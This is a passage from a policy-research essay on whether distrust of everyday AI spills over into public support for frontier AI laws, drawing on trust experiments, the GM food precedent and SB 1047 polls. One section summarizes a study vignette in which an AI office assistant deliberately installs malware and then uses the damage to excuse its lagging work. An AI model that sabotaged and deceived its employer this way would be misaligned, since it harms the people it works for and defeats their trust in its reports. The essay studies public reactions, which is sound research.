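The benefits algorithms in these experiments also do the same job, so it is fairly reasonable to expect one to have faults similar to another's. An airline's chatbot has much less in common with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

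### Deliberate sabotage by an AI

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked about much broader groups and included a comparison in which nothing went wrong. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software and uses the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts everyone's work. In the other, it installs ordinary software and the day passes normally. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to do bad things, such as breaking the law after being told not to.

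On a scale from 1 to 7, chatbot assistants in general scored 3.93 on likely wrongdoing after the sabotage and 2.74 after the normal day. Human assistants scored 3.49 and 2.67. The damage to the two groups' reputations did not differ significantly, which conflicts with the finding that people generalize more from algorithms than from humans. But the spillover argument requires only that opinions of AI get worse, whether or not opinions of human assistants do too.

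In the second experiment, which had 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions were about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general." Sabotage by an AI raised the score for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, or about 0.8 standard deviations, based on the published standard errors. Sabotage by a human left the score for all humans almost unchanged, at 4.15 compared with 4.05.

This is the best experimental support for the second premise of the spillover argument. Suspicion of all AIs rose nearly as much as suspicion of chatbots had in the first experiment, so people did not confine their suspicion to one kind of system. The rise was about two-fifths as large as the rise for Ezal. Participants who had read about the sabotage still thought AIs less likely than humans to do wrong.

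Sabotage, however, is an odd stand-in for everyday experience. The airline's chatbot only misread the woman's request, whereas an AI that secretly harms its employer is closer to the loss of control that frontier laws address. Someone alarmed by a news report of such sabotage would count here as having direct concern, even if they had no complaint about a refund. Manoli and colleagues also took their measurements right after people read the story, and they leave the question of whether the effect lasts to future research.

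### Where people keep systems apart

Later research suggests that much of the loss of trust is limited to the task or person that failed. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. When someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was only 3 to 4 points higher, even though they knew they were using the same system.

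In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed a survey experiment to test whether one algorithm's poor performance makes people averse to unrelated algorithms. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues, people were less willing to use the other algorithms.

When a person works with an AI system, the person may take the blame for a failure. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 219 participants judged an expert who worked with AI support. When the expert failed, participants trusted the expert less on all three measures, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The sample could have been too small to detect a small change in trust in the AI, and the researchers did not test whether trust in the expert fell more than trust in the AI.

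The benefits experiments support the same conclusion. When the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, participants rated the likelihood of a wrong decision at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm acting alone. Many everyday grievances visibly involve a person, such as a doctor, a hiring manager or a developer asking for a building permit, so people may blame AI much less in those cases.

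Ordinary chatbot errors don't seem to destroy trust in chatbots. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of people said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days, yet their views of AI's reliability were mixed to slightly positive. That figure may leave out people who gave up on chatbots after a bad experience. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, which followed people over several days, found that they penalized inaccurate algorithms heavily at first and less over time. Experiments that measure trust minutes after a failure may therefore be measuring it at its lowest point.

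People also trust AI much more for some purposes than for others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), average trust in AI agents was 3.33 for learning and 3.32 for travel, but 2.49 for mental health and emotional support. This shows that people don't think of AI as a single thing. However, a scandal involving one system could still lower all three scores and leave their order the same.

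### Whether a stupid machine can seem dangerous

If the woman in Pennsylvania concludes that all AI is as incompetent as the airline's chatbot, she has less reason than before to fear a catastrophe. According to this incompetence objection, people do generalize from one AI system to others, but this would lower their support for laws on frontier AI.

An abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments suggesting that people assume AI finds difficult whatever humans find difficult. When an AI fails at something easy for a human, they therefore expect it to be poor overall. A person who couldn't follow a refund request would be no help in building a weapon, but an AI model that couldn't follow one might still help. People also expect too much of an AI that succeeds at something humans find hard, so news of an AI solving a famous mathematical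 problem could undo the impression left by a chatbot that mishandled a refund request.

Polls suggest that the objection doesn't describe most people. The most common fear in ABC's October poll was that AI will hack secure systems, and people who fear that are unlikely to believe AI is useless. Bullock and colleagues also found a link between distrust of everyday AI and support for bans, which is further evidence against the objection. It may still apply to a minority, including some of the people Masley worries about, who dismiss AI as fake.

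"Trust in AI" covers different beliefs. A survey described in *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked separately whether AI will be accurate, whether it will have a positive effect on most people and whether it will be safe to use, then combined the answers into one index. A fall in such an index could mean that people think AI is less competent or more dangerous. In the two main sets of experiments, Longoni and colleagues described mistakes and asked about further mistakes, while Manoli and colleagues described wrongdoing and asked about further wrongdoing. Neither shows that a mistake leads people to expect wrongdoing, which would have to happen for distrust of chatbots to spill over into concern about catastrophic risk.

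### Whether the company takes the blame

Supporters of the spillover argument can reply that people distrust the company rather than the machine, so it doesn't matter how clever they think the machine is. Some research on blame supports this. Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. They also describe a study in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation.

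Longoni and colleagues asked 299 people about a benefits scandal involving an algorithm, a person or a brand, and found that suspicion spread more readily from one algorithm to another than from one company to another. Participants rated the likelihood of another algorithm failing at 5.14, compared with 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Longoni and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a brand's reputation suffered less when an algorithm had caused the harm than when an employee had.

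People may also blame a company that the law doesn't cover. The woman dealt with an airline, while a frontier law applies to the developer of the underlying model, whose name she may never have seen. She would have to extend her anger from the airline to the developer, and then want the developer regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg found that distrust of technology firms doesn't predict support for regulation, which makes that last step doubtful too.

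Public bodies that use AI seem more likely to lose trust when another body's AI fails. In the experiment on child abuse, participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person at one police department, then rated their trust in a different department that used the same kind of decision-maker for this work. Average trust was 2.52 out of 7 after the algorithm's failure and 4.02 after the person's, a gap of more than a standard deviation. Some of that gap must reflect a dislike of leaving such decisions to an algorithm. Still, it suggests that people can lose trust in institutions that had no part in the failure.

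### Mad cow disease and genetically modified food

In Europe in the 1990s, distrust of officials seems to have spread from one technology to another and ended in stricter policy. In 1996 Britain's health secretary announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) might be linked to a new form of a fatal brain disease in humans. He also said that the risk from eating beef was now likely to be extremely small. According to the standard account, given in *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, the government had responded late and communicated badly, and the public stopped trusting food regulators. A scandal over blood supplies contaminated with HIV had already damaged trust in several countries. Genetically modified (GM) crops arrived at this time, and the same kinds of officials had to vouch for them.

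The European Union introduced a de facto moratorium in 1998, according to The Scientist's *Consumer Fear Cancels European GM Research*. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* describes it as a halt to new approvals. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, meanwhile campaigned against GM food in supermarkets. In March 1999, Marks & Spencer became the first British supermarket to ban GM ingredients, and Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco followed, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. The moratorium came first, so the supermarkets' bans can't explain why it began.

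The incompetence objection does not apply here. Someone who thinks regulators missed a danger in beef can suspect that regulators will miss one in corn, whatever that person believes about genetic engineering. If distrust of everyday AI ever spreads to frontier AI in the same way, it may be because people saw officials fail to deal with deepfakes or chatbots and concluded that nobody competent is overseeing the largest developers.

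The strongest challenge to the standard account comes from PABE, a European research project that held focus groups on GM crops and food in five countries. Participants often brought up BSE, but they also mentioned many other scandals and described the authorities' conduct as normal rather than exceptional. The researchers concluded that it was wrong to assume people had trusted regulators until BSE. In their view, BSE was one more example for people who were already skeptical. If so, long-standing distrust of institutions was a common cause of the reactions to BSE and to GM food. However, the groups met after the crisis, so participants may have projected later suspicion onto earlier years. The researchers also call their comparisons between countries provisional because the groups were small.

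Times Higher Education's *Getting to the root of European opposition to GMOs* (2003) summarizes a report by INRA, France's agricultural research institute, which attributes the opposition to fears about food safety and a deepening distrust of agribusiness. *Mad cows, mad corn and mad communities* emphasizes differences in values and worldviews between societies. BSE could also have contributed under either explanation, but it would have mattered less.

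A comparison with North America doesn't settle the dispute. The contaminated-blood scandal also reached the United States, yet American farmers were soon growing more than half of their soybeans from GM seed. So a failure by health regulators was not enough to stop the technology, although what farmers plant is a poor guide to what shoppers want. In Canada, surveys cited in *The influence of GMO media strategies on public perceptions* found that many people trust the country's oversight of food safety but still doubt the benefits of GM and gene-edited products, so people can be skeptical of GM food without distrusting regulators.

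Opposition to GM food was also less firm than the moratorium might suggest, even in Britain, where BSE began. After a national debate called GM Nation?, a MORI survey published in Ipsos' *GM Food* found that 36% of the British public opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Although 85% thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health, 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. A strict policy can evidently survive without firm majority support, at least while uncertainty is widespread and few people are enthusiastic.

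The case is also a weak precedent for frontier laws because the moratorium restricted something people might eat, so distrust had moved from one everyday product to another. A closer parallel would have been a public demand for stricter control of engineered microbes in laboratories. But PABE's participants were generally more willing to accept medical uses of genetic modification than food uses, and they cared, among other things, about whether the modified organism stayed in a closed facility or was released into the environment.

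## What the polls on California's SB 1047 measured

Distrust of chatbots may make people want strict rules for AI developers, but politicians have little reason to act on that unless people still want the rules after hearing an opponent's arguments. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on catastrophic risk from AI, is a good test because both sides polled on it. In July 2024, one pollster found that Californians supported the bill by 59% to 20%, and a month later another found that they opposed it by 46% to 28%.

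### Opinions that people form during the interview

In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. So many people changed sides, and then changed back, that most of the movement looked random. Converse concluded that a small group held a real opinion and kept it, while the rest gave what he called non-attitudes, answers picked on the spot by people who had no opinion.

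Many answers to a poll about a state AI safety bill are likely to be formed on the spot, because most voters first hear of the bill from the interviewer and have only a few sentences of description to go on. Their answers needn't be random, since they may have firm general views, for example that companies should test dangerous products or that bureaucrats get in the way. But the description determines which of those views comes to mind.

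The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains signs of this. In the July poll, 22% of respondents weren't sure whether they supported the bill, and 38% weren't sure whether their state legislators should vote for it. Respondents also judged whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. The published results for that question have no "not sure" row, and 60% chose "just right." Many of that 60% had probably said a few questions earlier that they didn't know whether the bill should pass.

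Acquiescence bias explains less. Both the July pollster and the pollster who found that most people with an opinion opposed the bill asked whether people supported or opposed it. A strong tendency to agree would have raised support in both polls, yet only 28% supported the bill in the second.

### The results side by side

Groups with a stake in the bill commissioned most of the polls. The bill's co-sponsors, outside groups that formally promoted it, included the Center for AI Safety and Economic Security Project Action. According to The American Prospect, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned a statewide poll in May. That description matches David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action announced in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that it had commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus*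 (2024).

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, followed its July poll with another in early August, published as *Poll*. In September it wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

USC's *State poll* (2024) came from researchers at three universities, with funding from a research center at one of them. The poll unfavorable to the bill came from the firm Bold Decision, whose partner Adam Rosenblatt presented it in a memo (*California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024).

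| Pollster and client | Dates (2024) | Sample | Arguments read out | Support–oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | None against; the description lists possible catastrophes | 77%–not given | At least +54 |
| AI Policy Institute | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | For and against | 59%–20% | +39 |
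| AI Policy Institute | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | For and against, in at least some questions | 65%–25% | +40 |
| Bold Decision; client not named | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | Against only | 28%–46% | −18 |
| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | None against; the description lists possible catastrophes | 78%–12% | +66 |
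| USC and two other universities | September 12–25 | 1,685 likely California voters | Exact wording not in the release | 57%–15% | +42 |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | For and against | 62%–25% | +37 |

The widely reported 80% support comes from YouGov's second question, which asked whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill and offered no other answer. When people could say "not sure," 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. Without that option, the share in favor was 2 points higher and the share against was 8 points higher, so on balance the undecided leaned against the bill.

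YouGov used nearly the same description as David Binder Research and got nearly the same support, although four months had passed and most of its respondents lived outside California. In both polls, people read that a company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if tests showed that its system could help someone shut down the power grid or build a biological weapon. Few people will object to that requirement, and the description mentions no drawbacks.

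### What Bold Decision told voters

Bold Decision described the bill differently. It told respondents that the bill would create a state agency to determine "how AI models can be developed," that small startups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out orders from "state bureaucrats," and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. It did not tell respondents what the bill was meant to prevent. Just before this question, they had read an estimate that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years.

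The question was also misleading about who would pay. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model then known. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring." A spokeswoman for the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the question took its language directly from the bill and highlighted the financial penalties.

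Rosenblatt's memo doesn't name who paid for the survey. It was probably the Chamber, which promoted the results just before the final votes, defended the wording when a reporter asked about it, and is listed first among the bill's opponents in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024). The American Prospect calls it the Chamber's poll but doesn't report a payment or contract that would confirm it.

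### How much of the gap came from the wording

Net support fell 57 points, from +39 in the July poll to −18 in Bold Decision's. Chance could account for about 10 of those points, by a rough calculation from the published margins of error.

Differences between the respondents can't explain much of the rest of the gap. The AI Policy Institute broke its July results down by age, sex, race, education, party and employment in technology, and every group supported the bill on balance. Net support was lowest among Republicans, at +11 (44% for and 33% against). A sample made up entirely of people like them would still have come out 29 points above Bold Decision's result. The two firms' panels could have differed in ways that these categories miss, but enthusiasm for AI didn't make Bold Decision's respondents unusually hostile to government action, since only 33% had a positive view of AI and 26%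 had a negative one.

Timing explains even less. The AI Policy Institute finished its second poll on August 5, four days before Bold Decision started, and found net support of +40. Both polls were over before Wiener accepted further amendments in mid-August, as Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* describes, and before eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom for a veto on August 15. The American Prospect mentions a later August poll by the institute with 70% support, so the institute's figures were rising over the summer.

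That leaves more than 40 points to be explained by the wording, the preceding question and the choice of answers. Only an experiment that gave each description to a random half of one sample could measure the effect exactly, but comparing the questionnaires narrows down the cause. The July respondents also heard opponents' claims that the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of California and hit small developers hardest. They still supported it by almost three to one, after hearing that future models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bold Decision's respondents heard a harsher version of the opponents' case and no reason to support the bill.

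This counts against a strong form of spillover. If everyday distrust were enough to make people want AI developers supervised, many would have supported a new AI regulator without any mention of weapons, but only 28% did. The woman in Pennsylvania might have opposed the same bill if the pollster had described it as a fine on startups, even though she would have distrusted the airline's chatbot just as much.

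A voter's distrust of AI could still matter if she directs it at large companies. Bold Decision's question named small startups instead of the companies that people distrust, which may have removed the reason to support the bill. A pollster could test this by telling half the sample that the bill applies to small startups and the other half that it applies to the largest AI companies, while keeping everything else the same.

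### The questionnaire that a supporter and an opponent wrote together

The September poll with Ball is the most informative because each side could object to the other's wording. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certification, create a state board, and let the attorney general sue. They then read both sides' arguments. Opponents worried that the bill would harm open-source AI (models anyone can download and modify) and so concentrate power in a few companies, while supporters warned about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

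In September, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, so net support was within two points of the July figure. The supporters' case came first in July and last in September, so the order of the arguments doesn't seem to have mattered much. The universities' poll, whose funder had no stake in the bill, had a similar result. Californians who heard a fair summary in the summer of 2024 probably favored SB 1047 by a wide margin.

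The wording wasn't perfect. It included the bill's full title, which contains the words "Safe and Secure," and some respondents may have approved of the title rather than the bill's contents. Harm to open-source AI is also an abstract worry for most voters. Ball helped choose that argument, so nobody can accuse the institute of picking a weak one, but a warning about lost jobs might have persuaded more people.

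The later questions are a better test of firmness, because the same people heard more of the case against the bill:

| What respondents considered | With supporters | With opponents | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill and a short argument from each side | 62% | 25% | +37 |
| Further arguments from each side | 54% | 28% | +26 |
| Arguments together with the names of backers and critics | 48% | 33% | +15 |

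Some of this decline comes from the change of question. The first row shows support for the bill, and the others show which side people agreed with more. In July, the figure fell from 59% to 47% when the question changed from whether people supported the bill to whether they wanted legislators to vote for it, without any new argument. The opposing share also fell in July, from 20% to 15%, as people moved to "not sure." But in September it rose from 25% to 33%, so the opponents seem to have persuaded some people.

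The names had a different effect in each party. The supporters included Elon Musk and a large labor union, and the critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. The share of Democrats siding with supporters dropped from 61% to 50%, while the share of Republicans went from 46% to 47%. The arguments changed along with the names, so the names may not explain the whole change. Still, the gap between the parties shrank from 15 points to 3, which is hard to explain if people's answers came mainly from their own experience with AI.

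In the middle question, opponents argued that legislation should deal with AI's current harms, which is close to the case for putting everyday grievances first. Only 28% sided with the opponents. But the question also included their arguments about concentrated power and national rules, so the poll doesn't show how persuasive the argument about current harms would have been alone.

Support was therefore real but soft. Supporters still outnumbered opponents after two rounds of argument and in both parties, but support collapsed when people heard only the opponents' arguments. The AI Policy Institute called its early August results an "undeniable public mandate" for the strict version of the bill. But people in that poll also took sides on whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors, a question few voters can have had an opinion on before the interview.

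### Distrust of technology companies and support for the bill

David Binder Research found that 66% of likely voters distrusted technology companies to focus adequately on safety when developing AI, while 25% trusted them. This doesn't show that distrust is why 77% supported the bill. The YouGov poll announced by Economic Security Project Action had only two questions, both about the bill and neither about trust. Yet in the press release, Teri Olle of the group's California branch connects distrust with support for regulation, saying that most people don't trust Big Tech to regulate itself and want guardrails.

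David Binder Research's memo reports that 66% of voters distrusted the companies and 77% supported the bill, but not how many did both. At least 43% of voters must have done both, but that would be true even if distrust made people less likely to support the bill. The figures are consistent with anything from every distrustful voter supporting the bill, along with about a third of the others, to about two-thirds of the distrustful supporting it, along with everyone else.

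The institute's July breakdown is only indirect evidence, because the questionnaire had no question about distrust. It shows that 64% of people working in technology supported the bill, compared with 58% of everyone else. If support came mainly from unease among people outside the industry, one would expect technology workers to be less supportive than others. But technology workers may have grievances of their own, including fear for their jobs, and they were a small part of the sample.

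A poll by the Latino Community Foundation, a philanthropic network in California, comes closer to connecting an everyday grievance with the bill. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* reports that 44% of respondents called AI a bad idea that would cost people jobs, and that 56% called it "just a new tool." Economic Security Project Action cites 75% support for SB 1047 in the foundation's polling. If both results come from the same respondents, as seems likely, at least 31 of those 75 percentage points came from people who thought AI was just a new tool, which means at least 55% of that group supported the bill.

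A majority of these voters thus supported a frontier bill without sharing the fear about jobs. The fear could still have added support, since up to 100% of the voters who held it may have favored the bill. Gary Segura, the poll's lead researcher, said in a Latino Community Foundation release that Latino voters were "not alarmist" about AI and overwhelmingly favored reasonable regulation. That sounds more like a general preference for oversight than a way to express anger.

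### Massachusetts two years later

By the summer of 2026, voters knew much more about AI, and their opinions about a frontier bill might have become firmer. For its *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), MassINC Polling Group asked 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts between June 23 and July 1 about a proposal for their state. It would require the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties if they didn't. The proposal was supported by 75% of voters polled and opposed by 13%. The AI company Anthropic paid for the poll and, according to GBH, has long favored stronger government oversight than many of its competitors.

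Although 80% of the voters had heard at least a fair amount about AI, 81% had heard little or nothing about the lawmakers' efforts. Yet 88% gave an opinion on the proposal, so at least 69% of the sample judged a plan they barely knew or had just learned of.

As in Bold Decision's survey, earlier questions framed the issue, this time in the proposal's favor. Respondents had just estimated how likely AI was to enable weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks without legal safeguards, and they heard no argument against the proposal before judging it. The 75% is close to what David Binder Research and YouGov found with similar descriptions of SB 1047, even though SB 1047 would have required safeguards and this proposal relied more on plans and reports. About three-quarters of voters seem to support a law against AI catastrophe when it is described favorably, whatever the law requires.

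Some evidence suggests that people weren't agreeing to everything. The same legislation included a fund to support companies that develop or use AI, which only 50% wanted and 31% opposed. Respondents also rated nine specific duties for developers. On average, 68% of all respondents and 56% of Republicans strongly supported each duty (Koczela 2026, *How Massachusetts Sees AI*). GBH mistakenly gives the Republican figure as the average for all voters.

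The survey is more useful on spillover because people could describe their worries in their own words. Of the 65% who were more concerned than excited about AI, 32% mentioned jobs or the economy, more than any other subject. Another 15% mentioned abuse of power, which included AI taking over, and 8% mentioned effects on people, which included threats to humanity. Even if everyone in the last two groups was thinking of a catastrophe, they would be only about 15% of all voters.

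Most supporters of the proposal therefore didn't mention anything like the danger it addresses without being prompted. They probably weren't already thinking about that danger, but this doesn't show that worry about jobs led them to support the bill. Many may have accepted the danger when the interviewer described it, since 82% said that serious risks were at least somewhat likely without regulation. The question about worries was also about AI in general, so nobody explained in their own words why they supported the proposal.

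If concern about AI produced support, the most concerned groups should tend to be the most supportive. Koczela shows that pattern for political parties but the opposite for income:

| Group | More concerned than excited about AI | Average strong support for the nine duties |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 75% |
| Republicans | 57% | 56% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 74% | 63% |
| Household income of $250,000 or more | 51% | 70% |

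The poorest households were 23 percentage points more likely than the richest to be concerned, and 7 points less likely to support the duties strongly. Income also affects other things, including education and how readily people give a strong opinion, and the margin of error is larger for groups than for the whole sample. Spillover could still occur among people with similar incomes, but it can't be the main reason that richer voters in Massachusetts want strict duties for AI developers, unless their smaller worries about AI somehow have a greater effect on their views.

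## Who backed SB 1047 and why it was vetoed

Besides the polls on SB 1047, politicians could look at which organizations were willing to fight for it. The bill did not address deepfakes, hiring software or lost jobs. If groups with those grievances backed it anyway, everyday distrust may have won a frontier AI bill allies it would otherwise have lacked.

### What the bill required

An early version of State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or likely to perform as well as such a model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Computing gets cheaper over time, so that threshold would eventually have covered small companies. A later version therefore added a cost threshold. According to Brookings, the final bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to companies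 that spent more than $10 million altering one.

The purpose was to prevent "critical harms." In the early version these were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity.

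A model counted as hazardous only if the harm would have been significantly harder to cause without it. A chatbot that only repeated information available in any library would not have qualified.

The final bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent these harms, and to write and follow a safety protocol that covered testing, safeguards and protection against theft of the model. Developers could choose the protocol's details, but they had to publish a redacted copy and have an outside auditor check their compliance every year. They also had to be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control. The bill gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

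Wiener accepted several amendments in August 2024:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| When the attorney general could sue | Even before any harm, for negligent safety practices | Only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care," a long-established legal standard |
| Lying in safety documents | Perjury | Ordinary civil liability |
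| State oversight | A Frontier Model Division with broad duties | A smaller Board of Frontier Models |

Brookings considers the first change, which Anthropic had asked for, the most significant and thinks it made the bill much less protective. Wiener told KQED (*California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*) that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Newsom. None of the four changes addressed a complaint about everyday AI.

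### Who joined the coalition, and for what reasons

When the Judiciary Committee took up the bill in April, 41 organizations supported it. Most were AI safety groups or small technology firms, and the only labor organization was a council of iron workers.

The bill's three co-sponsors emphasized different concerns. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund cited researchers' warnings about extinction. Encode Justice, a youth group, wrote about national security and public safety. Economic Security California Action, the state branch of Economic Security Project Action, wrote about monopoly, a concern that doesn't depend on AI causing a catastrophe. It objected that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control the cloud computing and large models that startups need. An early version of the bill would have required transparent prices and banned price discrimination.

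By late September the coalition was much broader. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists as supporters the service workers' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW, the state labor federation, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists. The list doesn't include reasons, so we can't tell from it whether SEIU, UFCW and the federation joined because they were worried about jobs, corporate power or catastrophe.

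Other groups gave their reasons in letters to Newsom. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) reported on three, from SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her, a committee that helps elect progressive women. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' group, also sent a letter, and NAVA (2024), a voice actors' association, sent one jointly with the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

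| Group | Catastrophic risk | Grievance of its own |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological weapons | Deepfake pornography of members, theft of their likenesses |
| NOW | Experts' warnings about advanced AI | Harm to women, unaccountable technology companies |
| Fund Her | AI that thinks independently, after which safety rules would come too late | Social media's harm to children |
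| ParentsTogether Action | Large-scale risks to society | Threats to children from social media, companies' money and power |
| NAVA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy | None named | Deepfakes, falling trust in AI, an industry that fails to regulate itself |

SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 comes closest to the spillover argument. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, told Variety that the union backed the bill because it had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI." He then turned to much more powerful systems and asked why the state shouldn't build in some basic safety protocols now. SB 1047 would not have addressed fake nude images of actors, which aren't a critical harm as the bill defined it and can be made without a $100 million model. The union also had other AI bills it could support, as Newsom had signed two at its headquarters that month on digital replicas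 of performers.

SAG-AFTRA's grievance about AI may have made it receptive to the bill. But the other Hollywood unions did not get involved, according to Variety, although AI threatens many of their members' jobs too.

NAVA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy used public distrust most directly. They told Newsom that Americans' trust in AI had fallen from 50% to 35%, and that people had a right to be concerned because the industry had failed to regulate itself. They asked him to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on disclosing training data. They didn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so their support for a frontier law seems to have come from distrust of the industry.

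Three of the groups drew on bad experiences with social media. Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, told The Verge that her group had seen how much harm social media did to children and didn't want to be "stuck playing catch up again." ParentsTogether Action made a similar appeal. Nunes recalled that Congress had missed its chance to regulate social media early in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, a statement she issued as NOW's president. She had also told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

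This fits a common cause better than spillover. The distrust these groups formed over social media could have led them to support SB 1047 even if chatbots and deepfakes had not bothered anyone. NOW is a mixed case because it had also campaigned against nonconsensual deepfakes.

The letters are imperfect evidence of motive because their writers wanted to persuade Newsom. NOW reminded him that women had voted for him "time and time again," and ParentsTogether Action addressed him as a father. Wiener also held a press conference with NOW, youth groups and doctors, according to NOW's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*. Some allies may therefore have learned from the bill's sponsors to connect their own cause with catastrophic risk.

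The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) reported that more than 125 entertainers signed a public letter supporting the bill. The actor Mark Ruffalo made his own appeal on Instagram, warning of terrorist attacks, stolen jobs and deepfakes, according to the Daily Dot. He also urged Newsom not to "bow to the billionaires." Ruffalo listed everyday and catastrophic harms together, and his post doesn't show which of them made him care about the bill.

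Other supporters worked with frontier models and were directly concerned about them, so their support did not depend on an everyday grievance about AI. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. Anthropic concluded after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

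### Opponents who wanted laws on deepfakes and scams

Most opponents made economic arguments. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the startup incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They warned, among other things, that companies would leave California and that open-source AI would suffer. NAWBO-CA (2024), which represents women who own businesses, wrote about the cost of regulation and told legislators that members who merely use AI might fail to comply. This was a mistake on Brookings' reading of the bill, which gave duties only to developers that spent enormous sums. NOW also spoke for women, but it wrote about the harm from having no regulation.

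Some academics also objected. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would "cripple" university research, which depends on access to open models, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

A second argument against the bill was that lawmakers should address everyday harms instead. Andrew Ng, who runs an AI investment fund and teaches at Stanford, told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" rather than the concrete risks of actual applications. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he would love a law against nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, who heads an AI startup, preferred to talk about criminals who clone a mother's voice to steal money. After the bill passed, the industry group Chamber of Progress made the same case in *SB 1047 passes amidst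 growing chorus of opposition*, urging lawmakers to deal with real harms instead of a "theoretical scenario."

Wiener replied that other bills already covered algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and revenge porn, and that "you can't do everything in one bill." The legislature was considering several of them, so a legislator who cared about deepfakes could support both those bills and SB 1047.

These critics may have been sincere about deepfakes and scams, but they also had businesses or an industry to protect. SAG-AFTRA, whose members had appeared in deepfakes, and NOW, which wanted deepfakes banned, asked Newsom to sign the bill. At least in these cases, groups that had campaigned against everyday harms supported the frontier bill, while people in the AI business cited those harms as a reason to reject it.

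Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told Goldman that he agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable, but that it overlooked public bodies, charities and groups of researchers that train models together. His objection was about whom the bill would burden and had little to do with whether catastrophe or everyday harm deserved priority.

### What Newsom objected to

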